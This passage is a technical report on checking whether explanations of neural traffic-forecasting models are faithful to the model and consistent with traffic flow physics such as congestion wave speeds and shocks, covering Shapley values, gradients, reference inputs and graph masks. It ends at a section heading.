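# Testing whether explanations of traffic predictors match real traffic physics

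## What an explanation of a traffic forecast claims

A traffic predictor is a trained model that forecasts the speed or flow of vehicles at road sensors from the sensors' recent readings. Road authorities act on these forecasts within minutes. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, list ramp metering (signals that hold vehicles back at a motorway entrance), incident detection, variable message signs and journey time information among the uses. Most current predictors are neural networks, whose learned weights do not show why the model made a particular forecast. Explanation methods are meant to show why. An explanation is a statement, in numbers, a picture or words, of what a forecast depended on, such as "mostly the slow readings at the next junction ten minutes ago".

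People can interpret an explanation that attributes a traffic forecast to readings from the next junction as either of two claims, and one can be true while the other is false. The first is that the model would have given a different forecast if those readings had been different. The second is that, on the road itself, a queue at the next junction is growing towards the place in question.

### From a wire loop to a forecast

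Most of the data in this research come from inductive loop detectors, which are coils of wire in slots cut into the road surface. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, an electronics unit drives the loop at a frequency between 10 and 200 kHz. A vehicle over the loop lowers the loop's inductance, and the unit responds with a signal that can go to an operations centre. These detections give the flow, which Jiang and Luo (2021), in *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting*, define as the number of vehicles passing a place in a fixed period. The other quantity usually measured is speed. The common datasets hold one value per detector for each five-minute interval.

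A predictor also needs some record of how the detectors lie relative to one another. Researchers usually supply a graph, in which each detector is a node and a weighted edge links detectors that are close by road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, set the weight of the edge from detector $i$ to detector $j$ to

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ if } d_{ij} \leq \kappa, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

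where $d_{ij}$ is the driving distance from $i$ to $j$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the distances and $\kappa$ a cut-off. Driving distance matters because detectors on the two sides of one freeway can stand a few metres apart and record very different speeds.

The predictor receives an input window, typically the last hour of readings (twelve per detector), and forecasts traffic up to a set time ahead, called the horizon. *Wavelet-Inspired Multiscale Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2024) follows the usual practice of scoring forecasts 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. With 207 detectors, a one-hour window holds 2,484 readings, and the forecast for a single detector may depend on many of them.

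How readings from one detector come to affect the forecast at another depends on the design. The model of Li, Yu and colleagues, known as DCRNN, is a spatiotemporal graph neural network: it mixes information across the graph and carries it forward in time. The mixing step is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\theta_{k,1}\,(D_O^{-1}W)^k + \theta_{k,2}\,(D_I^{-1}W^{\mathsf{T}})^k\right)X.$$

Here $X$ holds one value per detector, and $D_O$ and $D_I$ contain the total weights of the edges leaving and entering each detector. Multiplying by $D_O^{-1}W$ replaces each detector's value with a weighted average over detectors downstream, where vehicles are going. The other matrix averages over detectors upstream, where vehicles come from. The power $k$ repeats the averaging, which brings in values from more distant detectors. Training sets the weights $\theta$. A recurrent unit (a network with a memory that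 it updates at every reading) applies this mixing at each five-minute step. By the end of the window, each detector's memory therefore contains information from readings at detectors several edges away. A second recurrent network turns these memories into forecasts.

The exchange improves accuracy. When Li, Yu and colleagues removed it, so that each detector had only its own history, validation error was much higher. A variant with an undirected graph had a mean absolute error of 3.81 mph an hour ahead on the Los Angeles data, compared with 3.60 mph for DCRNN. These comparisons show that readings from other detectors help to predict traffic, but not whether the model combines them in a way that corresponds to how congestion moves.

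Other predictors use a mechanism called attention to recompute the strength of each link from the current readings. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Based Spatial-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Flow Forecasting*, describe each raw attention score as the strength of the correlation between two detectors, then scale the scores so that each detector's weights sum to one. Such weights do not necessarily explain the forecast. Li, Chen and Jin object that researchers widely describe attention layers as capturing the influence of neighbouring places but seldom verify this.

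Four public datasets recur in this work. METR-LA contains speeds from 207 detectors on Los Angeles County highways, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY contains speeds from 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area, from the first half of 2017. Li, Yu and colleagues give its last day as 31 May, but Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *LargeST*, give 30 June, which fits their count of 52,116 five-minute records, or about 181 days. PEMS04 contains flows from 307 Californian detectors in January and February 2018, and PEMS08 contains flows from 170 in July and August 2016. The last three datasets are named after PeMS, the California transport department's Performance Measurement System. *Heterogeneity-Informed Meta-Parameter Learning for Spatiotemporal Time Series Forecasting* (2024) counts all four among the most commonly used benchmarks in the field.

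Some datasets are better than others for testing explanations. Liu and colleagues found no descriptive data about individual detectors in PEMS04 or PEMS08, so users do not know exactly where the detectors are. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY are better for checking whether a slowdown could have travelled from one detector to another in the time available, because this requires the detectors' positions and directions of travel.

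### Who reads an explanation, and what they do with it

Suppose that at 8:00 a predictor forecasts that speed at detector A will fall from 60 to 35 mph by 8:15. The most common kind of explanation divides that 25 mph fall among the inputs, and each input's share is its attribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines the attribution problem as distributing a model's output for one case over its input features. Here, 15 mph might go to the 7:50 reading from detector B four miles downstream, 6 mph to A's latest reading, and 4 mph to everything else. The delay between B's 7:50 reading and the moment being forecast, 8:15, is 25 minutes.

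A model developer would use this explanation to look for faults. If it had attributed the 15 mph to a detector that was stuck at one value all morning, the developer would drop that detector or repair its data, and then retrain the model.

A control-room operator has a different decision to make, and only a few minutes to make it. If B is at the top of the list, the operator might check the camera at B and hold vehicles back at the ramps between A and B, since those vehicles would join the queue. If the operator recognised nothing in the explanation, they might give the forecast less weight.

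A road planner works over months and would gather many explanations. If forecasts of congestion across a district kept resting on one junction, the planner might study that junction for rebuilding. *Counterfactual explanations for deep learning-based traffic forecasting* comes nearer to this use, because it concerns how features of the urban surroundings affect forecasts. (A counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the inputs that would have produced a different forecast.)

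The developer can use an explanation that describes only the model, but the operator and the planner need one that also holds for the road, because they will make changes to the road. *From Data to Actions in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2020) argues that explanations can help traffic managers place appropriate trust in a model and use it in their decisions. It also describes the link between advanced deep learning models and what road operators need from forecasts as very weak, and criticizes many data-driven models for ignoring elementary knowledge of traffic. If that is right, a predictor's accuracy doesn't show that it has learned traffic physics.

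Accuracy scores do not show how a predictor uses its inputs. In an early paper on this point, *What Lies Beneath*, Barredo-Arrieta, Laña and Del Ser (2019) applied explanation tools to random forests (collections of decision trees) and recurrent neural networks that predicted real traffic. They found that methods with the same score could treat the input variables differently. Two predictors may therefore be equally accurate on last year's data, while one of them may be relying on a pattern that will not hold next year.

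### Three separate questions

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction does not depend on language.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and would do better at their task, although the highlights have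 nothing to do with how the model works. By the same argument, if a control room makes better decisions with explanations on the screen, this shows that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model. An explanation may be adequate for some inputs and poor for others. For a traffic predictor, the obvious division is between free-flowing and congested periods. A good average over the whole day could hide poor explanations at rush hour, when people most want them.

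This report measures physical agreement, meaning how well the influences in an explanation match those that traffic flow theory allows in direction, delay and distance. Li, Chen and Jin point out that most explanations can't be checked against an outside measurement, but explanations of traffic forecasts can, because road sensors record the physical state of the network at every interval. They add that researchers rarely make the comparison. They also cite work by Tygesen and colleagues in which a learned graph routed information towards congested places regardless of how far apart they were. That could be a real discovery about congestion, or it could be a sign that busy places are busy at the same hours.

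Measuring physical agreement compares the explanation with real traffic, so we learn about the model only to the extent that the explanation is faithful to it.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces an expert. Plausibility is useful, but it is the easiest of the three properties to produce. *Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models* (2024) presents language models as a way to accompany forecasts with convincing explanations in easily understood narratives. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar arrangement, in which a text generator learns from examples of written explanations, and conclude that it favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. A language model trained on traffic engineering textbooks can write a good paragraph about a queue spreading upstream whether or not the forecast depended on one.

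### True to the model, true to the data, true to the road

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a distinction that resembles the one between faithfulness and physical agreement but differs from it. The paper is about Shapley values, which are attributions computed by revealing a model's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each input changes the expected output. The method needs a rule for filling in the inputs that are still hidden. The interventional rule fills them in without regard to the known inputs, while the observational rule infers them from the known inputs, using correlations in the data.

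A toy predictor shows how much this matters for neighbouring detectors. Suppose it outputs the reading at detector A as its forecast and ignores detector B, whose readings have a correlation of 0.9 with A's. Both detectors' readings are normally distributed and standardised to an average of 0, and both detectors now read 1. The interventional rule gives A the whole forecast, 1, and B nothing. Under the observational rule, if B comes first, knowing B raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.9, and A adds 0.1. If A comes first, A adds 1 and B adds 0. Averaging the two orders gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, even though the predictor never uses B.

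Chen and colleagues saw the same thing in health data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index, and the observational rule still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index.

They prefer different rules for different purposes. For a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they prefer the interventional rule. In their test, changing the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the observational rule ranked highest. For a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response, they prefer the observational rule. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, it recovered more of the 40 from a sparse model, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out but that were correlated with the ones it used.

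The phrase "true to the data" can mislead an auditor of traffic predictors, because an attribution can be true to the data without agreeing with traffic physics. The data contain spurious correlations, which help prediction but don't reflect any influence of one place on another. For example, two freeways on opposite sides of a city both fill at eight in the morning because people start work at nine. An attribution that follows the data will include that link as readily as a real one. The loan case is a closer comparison for finding out what a predictor relies on.

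### Four combinations

Suppose detector C is on another freeway, 40 miles from detector A by road, and traffic slows down at both at about the same time every weekday. Nothing that happened at C at 7:50 could have affected A by 8:15, since even a vehicle driving straight there would have had to average 96 mph. A predictor that learns its own graph can still link the two detectors.

| | Explanation credits a physically possible influence | Explanation credits a physically impossible influence |
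|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model uses the queue at B, and the explanation credits B. | The model uses the slowdown at C, and the explanation credits C. |
| **Unfaithful** | The model uses C, but the explanation credits B. | The model uses B, but the explanation credits C. |

A check against physics alone would pass both cases in the left-hand column, including the one where the model is actually using C. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case in court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not describe how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case. The unfaithful case on the right is harmful in a different way, because a developer who believed the explanation would try to repair a model that was working properly. Both are reasons to test whether an explanation is faithful before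 comparing it with real traffic.

The remaining case is a faithful explanation of a wrong model. This is about the most useful result an explanation method can give a developer, because it shows which input is at fault. The developer can then test this by removing C, retraining, and comparing the errors on days when the two freeways behaved differently. The explanation probably looks odd to a traffic engineer, so a team that kept only plausible explanations would discard the one that exposed the fault.

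The operator is in a worse position, because ordinary weekdays seem to confirm the explanation. C slows down, the model predicts that A will follow, and A does. An operator who concludes from this that congestion travels from C to A is wrong. When a crash happens at C, the model predicts a slowdown at A that never comes, and the operator, seeing C at the top of the list, holds traffic at A's ramps unnecessarily. A crash at B while C is clear could be worse, since the model may miss a real queue. Until someone has checked whether congestion actually travels from C to A, the operator's screen should read "this forecast used readings from C", not "congestion is coming from C".

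## What traffic physics predicts that an explanation can be checked against

Whether a slowdown could have travelled from one detector to another depends on how fast and in which direction changes in traffic move along a road. Lighthill and Whitham published a theory of this in 1955, and Richards independently proposed an equivalent one in 1956. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) derives the theory from three equations.

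### From counting vehicles to the speed of a wave

The theory describes traffic by its flow $q$ (here in vehicles per hour), its density $k$ (vehicles per kilometre of road) and its speed $u$. These are related by definition:

$$q = k u.$$

The second equation is the conservation law, which holds because vehicles do not appear or vanish in the middle of a road:

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = 0,$$

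where $x$ is distance in the direction of travel and $t$ is time. If 1,800 vehicles an hour enter a stretch of road and 1,500 leave it, the stretch gains 300 vehicles an hour.

In the third equation, the flow at any point depends only on the density there, so that $q = Q(k)$. The curve $Q$ is called the fundamental diagram. It starts at zero on an empty road, rises to the road's capacity at the critical density, and falls back to zero at the jam density, where vehicles stand still. Boyles and colleagues emphasise that this equation is an assumption about driver behaviour, whereas the other two follow from basic principles.

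Putting the third equation into the second gives

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + Q'(k)\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial x} = 0,$$

which means that a given density moves along the road at speed $Q'(k)$, the slope of the fundamental diagram. This is the wave speed. Below the critical density the slope is positive and changes travel downstream. Above it the slope is negative and they travel upstream.

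The way drivers behave helps explain this result. In free flow, drivers have room to keep their own speed, so a dense group of vehicles stays dense as it moves, and the next detector registers it when the vehicles arrive. In congestion, drivers have to respond to the vehicle in front. When one brakes, the next brakes a moment later and a little farther back, so the slowdown moves upstream even though every vehicle is going forwards.

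Where the density jumps abruptly, as at the tail of a queue, the slope at a single point is no use. The jump is called a shock, and its speed follows from the requirement that the vehicles entering it on one side must come out on the other:

$$s = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{k_2 - k_1}.$$

### A worked corridor

Take one freeway lane with a free speed of 100 km/h, a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour and a jam density of 120 vehicles per km. The simplest fundamental diagram is a triangle:

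$$Q(k) = \min\{100k,\; 20(120 - k)\}.$$

The critical density is 2,000/100 = 20 vehicles per km. Beyond it, the flow falls from 2,000 to zero over the next 100 vehicles per km, so waves in congestion travel upstream at 20 km/h. (In a standing queue that starts to move, this amounts to each driver setting off 1.5 seconds after the one ahead.)

If two detectors are 2 km apart, a change in congested traffic takes 6 minutes to travel upstream from one to the other, while a change in free flow takes 1.2 minutes to travel downstream.

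Suppose next that 1,800 vehicles an hour, at a density of 18 vehicles per km, meet a bottleneck that passes only 1,500 an hour. On the congested side of the triangle, a flow of 1,500 corresponds to a density of 45 vehicles per km and a speed of 33 km/h, so these are the conditions in the queue. The shock formula gives (1,500 − 1,800)/(45 − 18) = −11.1 km/h, which means the queue's tail moves upstream at 11.1 km/h. Counting vehicles gives the same answer, because 300 more vehicles arrive than leave each hour and each kilometre of new queue holds 27 more vehicles than that kilometre did before.

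The tail therefore needs 10.8 minutes to cover the 2 km, while a wave inside the queue needs 6. An auditor who expected 6 minutes in both cases could reject a correct explanation of how the congestion arrived. If arrivals drop to 1,200 an hour, the formula gives +9.1 km/h, so the tail moves back towards the bottleneck while waves inside the queue still travel upstream at 20 km/h.

### What researchers have measured

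Congestion waves travel at similar speeds on real freeways. Drawing on many studies, *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling* reports that stop-and-go waves move upstream at 15 ± 5 km/h. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010), in *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*, give 15 to 20 km/h and report that the speed depends on the country and the mix of vehicles, but not on the type of congestion. The tail of a long queue, by contrast, has no characteristic speed and can move upstream or downstream, as in the example.

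Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) made more detailed measurements in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, using camera recordings of vehicle trajectories on Interstate 24 in Tennessee from six days in late 2022. They tracked the edge of each wave where vehicles dropped below a chosen speed and the edge where they rose above it again. With the threshold at 15 mph, the edge where vehicles slowed travelled at an average of 18.8 to 20.6 km/h, depending on the lane, and the edge where they sped up at 17.8 to 18.8 km/h, so the waves widened as they travelled. These averages exclude waves that travelled less than half a mile because their speeds were highly random, which makes one brief disturbance a poor test of an explanation.

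An auditor should use measured wave speeds rather than a rule of thumb. Boyles and colleagues' rule is that the wave speed in congestion is often a third to a half of the free speed. On the example corridor that would be 33 to 50 km/h, well above what the freeway studies found.

A tougher test is whether the theory can predict readings that the researchers have held back. Treiber, Kesting and Wilson (2009), in *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data*, tried this on England's M42 motorway, which has loops about every 100 metres. They kept a few loops and filled the gaps by assuming that changes travel upstream at 15 km/h in congestion and downstream at 70 km/h in free flow. Then they compared the results with readings from loops halfway between those they kept. Their method was about as accurate with loops 2.5 km apart as ordinary smoothing was with loops 1 km apart.

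That is good evidence for the upstream speed but weaker evidence for the downstream speed. When they raised the free-flow speed to 200 km/h and lowered the congested speed to 12 km/h on German data, the reconstruction still looked better than ordinary smoothing. They found the method most sensitive to the congested speed.

### What five-minute readings hide

On the example corridor, the free-flow delay over 2 km is 1.2 minutes, so a group of vehicles will usually raise both detectors' five-minute averages in the same interval, and the data can't show which rose first. The 6-minute delay in congestion appears as a lag of one or two readings. Thirty-minute readings are too coarse to show either delay. For a wave to take one full interval to travel between detectors, they must be 1.7 km apart in congestion and 8.3 km apart in free flow with five-minute readings, or 10 km and 50 km apart with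 thirty-minute readings.

Chen and Rakha (2019), in *Automatic Freeway Bottleneck Identification and Visualization Using Image Processing Techniques*, ran into this problem when they used five-minute speeds to calculate how fast seven queues grew on Interstate 66 in Virginia on one day in June 2013. Five queues grew at between 6.6 and 16.4 km/h, which is reasonable for queue tails. The other two values were 25.4 and 46.5 km/h, above the maximum of 23.5 km/h that their fundamental diagram allowed. In both cases, the data showed the congestion spreading from one end to the other in a single five-minute step, but the true delay could have been anything up to ten minutes. Chen and Rakha suggested measurement error, data resolution or mistakes in identifying the congestion as possible causes, and replaced both values with the maximum.

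Coarse readings can even make influence appear to run in the wrong direction. Molavipour, Bassi and colleagues (2020), in *Causality Graph of Vehicular Traffic Flow*, estimated how much one sensor's readings help to predict another's, once the other sensors' readings are known. In their first simulation, of an uncongested road, all the links ran downstream when vehicles took one time step to get from each sensor to the next. When vehicles could pass two sensors within the same step, upstream links appeared too, and the strongest was 60% as strong as the strongest downstream link. The upstream links appeared because the measure counts an influence within one step in both directions.

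They found a similar mixture in real five-minute flows from Interstate 5 in Fresno and suggested the same cause. So an explanation that assigns importance to a downstream detector is not by itself evidence that the model has detected a queue.

Stop-and-go traffic adds another difficulty. Treiber and colleagues (2010) give 4 to 60 minutes as the typical time between waves. If waves come every 4 minutes and take 6 minutes to reach the next detector, an analyst can easily match a wave at one detector with a different wave at the other. Five-minute averages would smooth out most of these waves anyway.

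### Five predictions

The table lists what an explanation should contain if it is faithful and the model relies on real influences. The numbers are for the example corridor.

| Prediction | What the explanation should show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | In congestion, the forecast depends on detectors downstream. In free flow, it depends on detectors upstream. | The order of the detectors on each side of the road, and speeds to tell the two states apart |
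| Delay | Over 2 km: 6 minutes inside a queue, 10.8 minutes for the arrival of the queue's tail, 1.2 minutes in free flow | Distances by road. Five-minute readings can do for congestion over several kilometres, but free flow needs readings every minute or faster. |
| Reach | A reading from 15 minutes earlier matters only if it comes from within 25 km upstream or 5 km downstream. | Distances by road and the exact time of each reading |
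| Change of direction | Attribution moves from upstream to downstream detectors when congestion sets in. | The time of onset at each detector, on many days |
| Same flow, two states | A reading of 1,500 vehicles an hour has a different effect at 100 km/h than at 33 km/h. | Flow together with speed or density, from the same detector |

The reach prediction comes from what Boyles and colleagues call the domain of dependence, which is all the earlier places and times that could have affected traffic at a given place and time. The fastest waves in each direction set its limits. In the earlier example, detector B's reading came from four miles downstream with a delay of 25 minutes. That implies a wave of about 15 km/h, which is well within those limits and close to the measured speeds.

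The forecast horizon complicates the delay prediction. When a model forecasts 15 minutes ahead, its newest reading is 15 minutes older than the moment it is forecasting, so it can't use a reading taken 6 minutes before that moment. The wave that will arrive at that moment is now 5 km downstream if the road is congested, or 25 km upstream if traffic is flowing freely. For a forecast an hour ahead, the distances are 20 km and 100 km. A detector that far away may lie outside the network, in which case the model has to rely on something else, such as the usual pattern for that time of day.

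The last row matters because the same flow can occur in both free flow and congestion. Suppose the flow at a detector rises from 1,500 to 1,600 vehicles an hour. In free flow, the density rises from 15 to 16 vehicles per km and the speed stays at 100 km/h. In congestion, the density falls from 45 to 40 vehicles per km and the speed rises from 33 to 40 km/h. A model that has learned this will respond differently to the same rise in flow in the two states.

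On the free-flow side of the triangle, speed does not change with density, so speed readings alone contain almost no trace of free-flow waves. The speed datasets METR-LA and PEMS-BAY are therefore suitable for testing the theory's predictions about congestion, but hardly for testing those about free flow.

### Where the simple theory fails

**Ramps without sensors.** The conservation law can be used as a check only where detectors count every vehicle that joins or leaves. If 300 vehicles an hour join from a ramp without a sensor, the flow rises from 1,500 to 1,800 between two detectors and nothing in the data accounts for it. Molavipour and colleagues warn that leaving out a sensor can also make two places seem to influence each other when both are responding to the same unmeasured traffic.

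If ramps are missing from the data, any test that balances vehicle counts is unreliable, but the direction and delay of waves in congestion can still be checked. According to the review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, ramps and intersections do not influence the speed at which jams propagate. Ji and colleagues did find less regular waves in the outer lanes, and thought ramps might be the reason.

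**Traffic signals.** Each red light creates its own queue. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, vehicles arrive at 1,100 an hour and the queue grows upstream at 5 mph. The queue clears after the light turns green, and the cycle repeats. A five-minute average blends several cycles, so signalled streets have no single delay to test.

Jams branch at junctions, so the direction in which they spread can also be predicted only on average. Saberi, Ashfaq and colleagues (2019), in *A simple contagion process describes spreading of traffic jams in urban networks*, point out that jams in a street network spread in several directions. In a simulation of Melbourne, they counted the congested links upstream of each congested link, then repeated the count after assigning congestion levels to links at random. The largest upstream cluster in the simulation was about twice the size of the largest in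 the random version. Congestion in a city therefore tends to spread upstream, but the tendency is visible only across many links.

**Rerouting.** Suppose a phone app warns drivers of a crash 40 km ahead and some of them leave at the next exit. Traffic at that exit changes within minutes, whereas a congestion wave would have taken two hours to get there. The crash really does influence traffic at the exit, even though it lies outside the domain of dependence. Where drivers have a choice of route, an attribution outside that domain is a reason to look for a diversion before calling the link spurious.

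The **capacity drop** means that vehicles leave a jam at a lower rate than the same road can carry in free flow. Rehborn, Klenov and Palmer (2010), in *Common Traffic Congestion Features studied in USA, UK, and Germany*, cite one-minute data in which the maximum free flow was about 1.5 times the flow out of a jam. At that ratio, the outflow on the example corridor would be 1,333 vehicles an hour instead of 2,000. The shock formula then gives a speed of 12.5 km/h, in the same direction as before, for the front where vehicles leave a standing jam, and the delay over 2 km rises from 6 to 9.6 minutes.

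### Kerner's dispute with the standard theory

The physicist Boris Kerner rejects the fundamental diagram. His three-phase theory distinguishes free flow from two phases of congestion, wide moving jams and synchronized flow. Wide moving jams travel upstream through any bottleneck at a steady speed, while the downstream edge of synchronized flow often stays fixed at the bottleneck. Rehborn and colleagues, who apply the theory, explain that the steady states of synchronized flow fill an area of the flow-density plane, so one density can occur with many different flows.

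Kerner also disagrees about how congestion begins. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) describes breakdown as a change from free to synchronized flow triggered by a local disturbance. On this view, the same busy but free-flowing traffic can break down on one day and not on another. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) calls the three-phase theory "incommensurable with all earlier traffic flow theories".

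Treiber, Kesting and Helbing think the difference between three-phase models and models with a fundamental diagram is much smaller than that. They simulated ordinary models with a fundamental diagram and found that, with suitable parameters, these produced patterns that supporters of three-phase theory had attributed only to that theory. They also set one parameter of a three-phase model so that its area of states shrank to a single curve, and the patterns stayed essentially the same. They concluded that three-phase models explain no more observations than the simpler ones, except perhaps the fluctuations in synchronized flow. They are a party to the dispute, and they accept that several mechanisms fit the same observations.

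An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, because the two sides agree on most of what a test needs. Rehborn and colleagues give about 15 km/h for the upstream speed of a jam's downstream front, and *Criterion for traffic phases in single vehicle data*, which also supports the three-phase theory, reports 15.8 km/h. Rehborn and colleagues also use the shock formula to track jams. They object only to reading the flows and densities off a curve, so they take them from detectors on either side of the jam. Auditors can do the same where the data allow it. They should not infer a congested density from a flow reading alone (as the example did for its queue density of 45), or assume that a given flow always leads to breakdown.

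The safest of the five predictions is that disturbances travel upstream in congestion, which holds in all the freeway measurements and in both theories. The prediction that they change direction when congestion begins also holds, although five-minute speeds show only the congested side of the change clearly. The same flow can still occur in two states, because Kerner's theory adds further states but keeps these two. The predicted delay holds only as a range: at 10 to 20 km/h, a wave needs 6 to 12 minutes to cover 2 km. The predicted reach holds as an outer limit on roads where drivers have no other route. On such a road, an auditor can reasonably reject a link that would need a congestion wave of 60 km/h, but not one whose delay is 9 minutes where the triangular diagram gives 6.

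## Producing an explanation and checking that it describes the model

To compare an explanation with the speed of a congestion wave, an auditor needs to know which detectors a forecast depended on and how old their readings were. Some explanation methods provide both, while others provide only the detectors or only the links between them. Any of these methods can be wrong about the model, so that is the first thing to test.

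### Shapley values and gradients

A predictor with two inputs is enough to show how most of these methods work. Let its forecast be

$$\text{forecast} = 0.6 \times \text{own speed} + 0.4 \times \text{downstream speed},$$

in km/h. The detector itself reads 90, and the next one downstream reads 30 because a queue has formed there. The forecast is 54 + 12 = 66.

The Shapley value of input $i$, averaged over every order of revealing the inputs, is

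$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when the model has only those. The 2,484 readings in a one-hour window from 207 detectors form $2^{2484}$ such sets, so software can only estimate the values. A common estimator, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a random sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the estimates.

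Mo, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering the Precursors of Traffic Breakdowns Using Spatiotemporal Graph Attribution Networks*, applied this approach to a graph network trained on flow, speed and density from Interstate 24 in Tennessee. They divided the road into cells 0.1 miles long and mapped Shapley values over the cells around the one being forecast. The most influential cells were not always the nearest, and they concluded that the lane next to a merging area was the main source of disturbances. That conclusion is about the road, but the Shapley values describe at most the model, and the paper reports no test of whether they describe it correctly. They also used separate masks for places and times. For the window above, this would reduce the number of values to estimate from 2,484 to 219, but none would belong to a particular detector at a particular time.

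Another way to save effort is to divide the credit in two stages. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) first divide it among the events in a changing graph, then divide each event's share among its features. Using the second stage, they found that a commonly used implementation of one temporal graph network was extracting timestamps wrongly. In traffic, the first stage could divide the credit among detectors, and the second could divide each detector's share among its twelve readings.

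Gradients are cheaper. The gradient for a reading is the change in the forecast per unit change in that reading, which in the example is 0.6 or 0.4 whatever the detectors read. In a neural network, however, the gradient can be zero for a reading that matters a great deal. If a model stops responding once the downstream speed is below 40, its gradient at 30 is zero, even though the forecast would be much higher on a clear road. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

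$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

*Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) uses this method because Shapley estimates require too much computation for long sequences with many inputs. The paper also cites the method's useful property of completeness, which means that the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and the model's output for the reference input.

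### How the reference input changes the answer

Shapley values also need a reference to fill in the readings that are still hidden. In the linear example, both methods give each reading a score equal to its weight times its difference from the reference, so changing the reference changes the scores.

| Reference (own, downstream) | Forecast at the reference | Own reading | Downstream reading | Question answered |
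|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | +54 | +12 | Why is the forecast above zero? |
| 100, 100 (free flow) | 100 | −6 | −28 | Why is it below free flow? |
| 85, 30 (usual at this hour) | 63 | +3 | 0 | Why is it faster than usual? |

All three rows describe the same model correctly. Someone who wants to know about congestion needs the free-flow row, in which the queue accounts for most of the slowdown. In the first row the queue seems to contribute slightly to a healthy speed, and in the last its contribution is zero because the queue is there every day.

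Zero is a common default but usually a poor choice for speeds, because a speed of zero means a standing jam and some datasets also use zero to mark a missing reading. Mo and colleagues multiply removed inputs by zero, and the meaning of that zero depends on whether they do this before or after the readings are rescaled. Many predictors rescale their readings so that the average becomes zero. If the average speed were 60 km/h, a zero inserted after rescaling would stand for 60 km/h, and the attributions would be +18 and −12.

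Free flow has its own drawback as a reference. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates Integrated Gradients into two factors, the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradient. When a detector records free flow, its distance from the reference is close to zero, so its attribution is too, however heavily the model relies on that detector. An auditor who uses a free-flow reference therefore can't test whether forecasts in free flow depend on upstream detectors.

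One can also average over many references drawn from the data, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as more stable. But if the sample includes both nights and rush hours, the average combines comparisons that answer different questions. For congestion, it seems better to draw references from real periods when the same stretch of road was clear.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cites studies in which Shapley methods and Integrated Gradients gave almost identical results when they used the same reference, and others in which the results varied greatly between references. Agreement between these two methods is therefore weak confirmation if both used the same reference. Agreement is lower across a wider range of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between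 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the result.

### Learned masks and attention weights

GNNExplainer, a method from 2019, leaves the trained model alone and gives each link in the graph a number $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which scales the information passing along that link. For a forecast, one can choose these numbers by minimising

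$$|f(G) - f(m \odot G)| + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

The first term keeps the forecast close to the original, and the second masks out as many links as possible. This leaves a small subgraph, perhaps three links leading to detector A. A related method, PGExplainer, trains a separate network to produce the masks, which avoids optimizing a new mask for every forecast. A mask has no sign, so it does not show whether a link raised or lowered the forecast.

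Attention weights need no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. In each layer, a detector's new state is a weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed states, and researchers read each weight as that neighbour's importance. But a neighbour with a large weight contributes very little if its transformed state is close to zero. Also, from the second layer onwards, a neighbour's state already contains information from its own neighbours, so a large weight on detector B may reflect readings from B's neighbour C.

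### Models that select their own inputs

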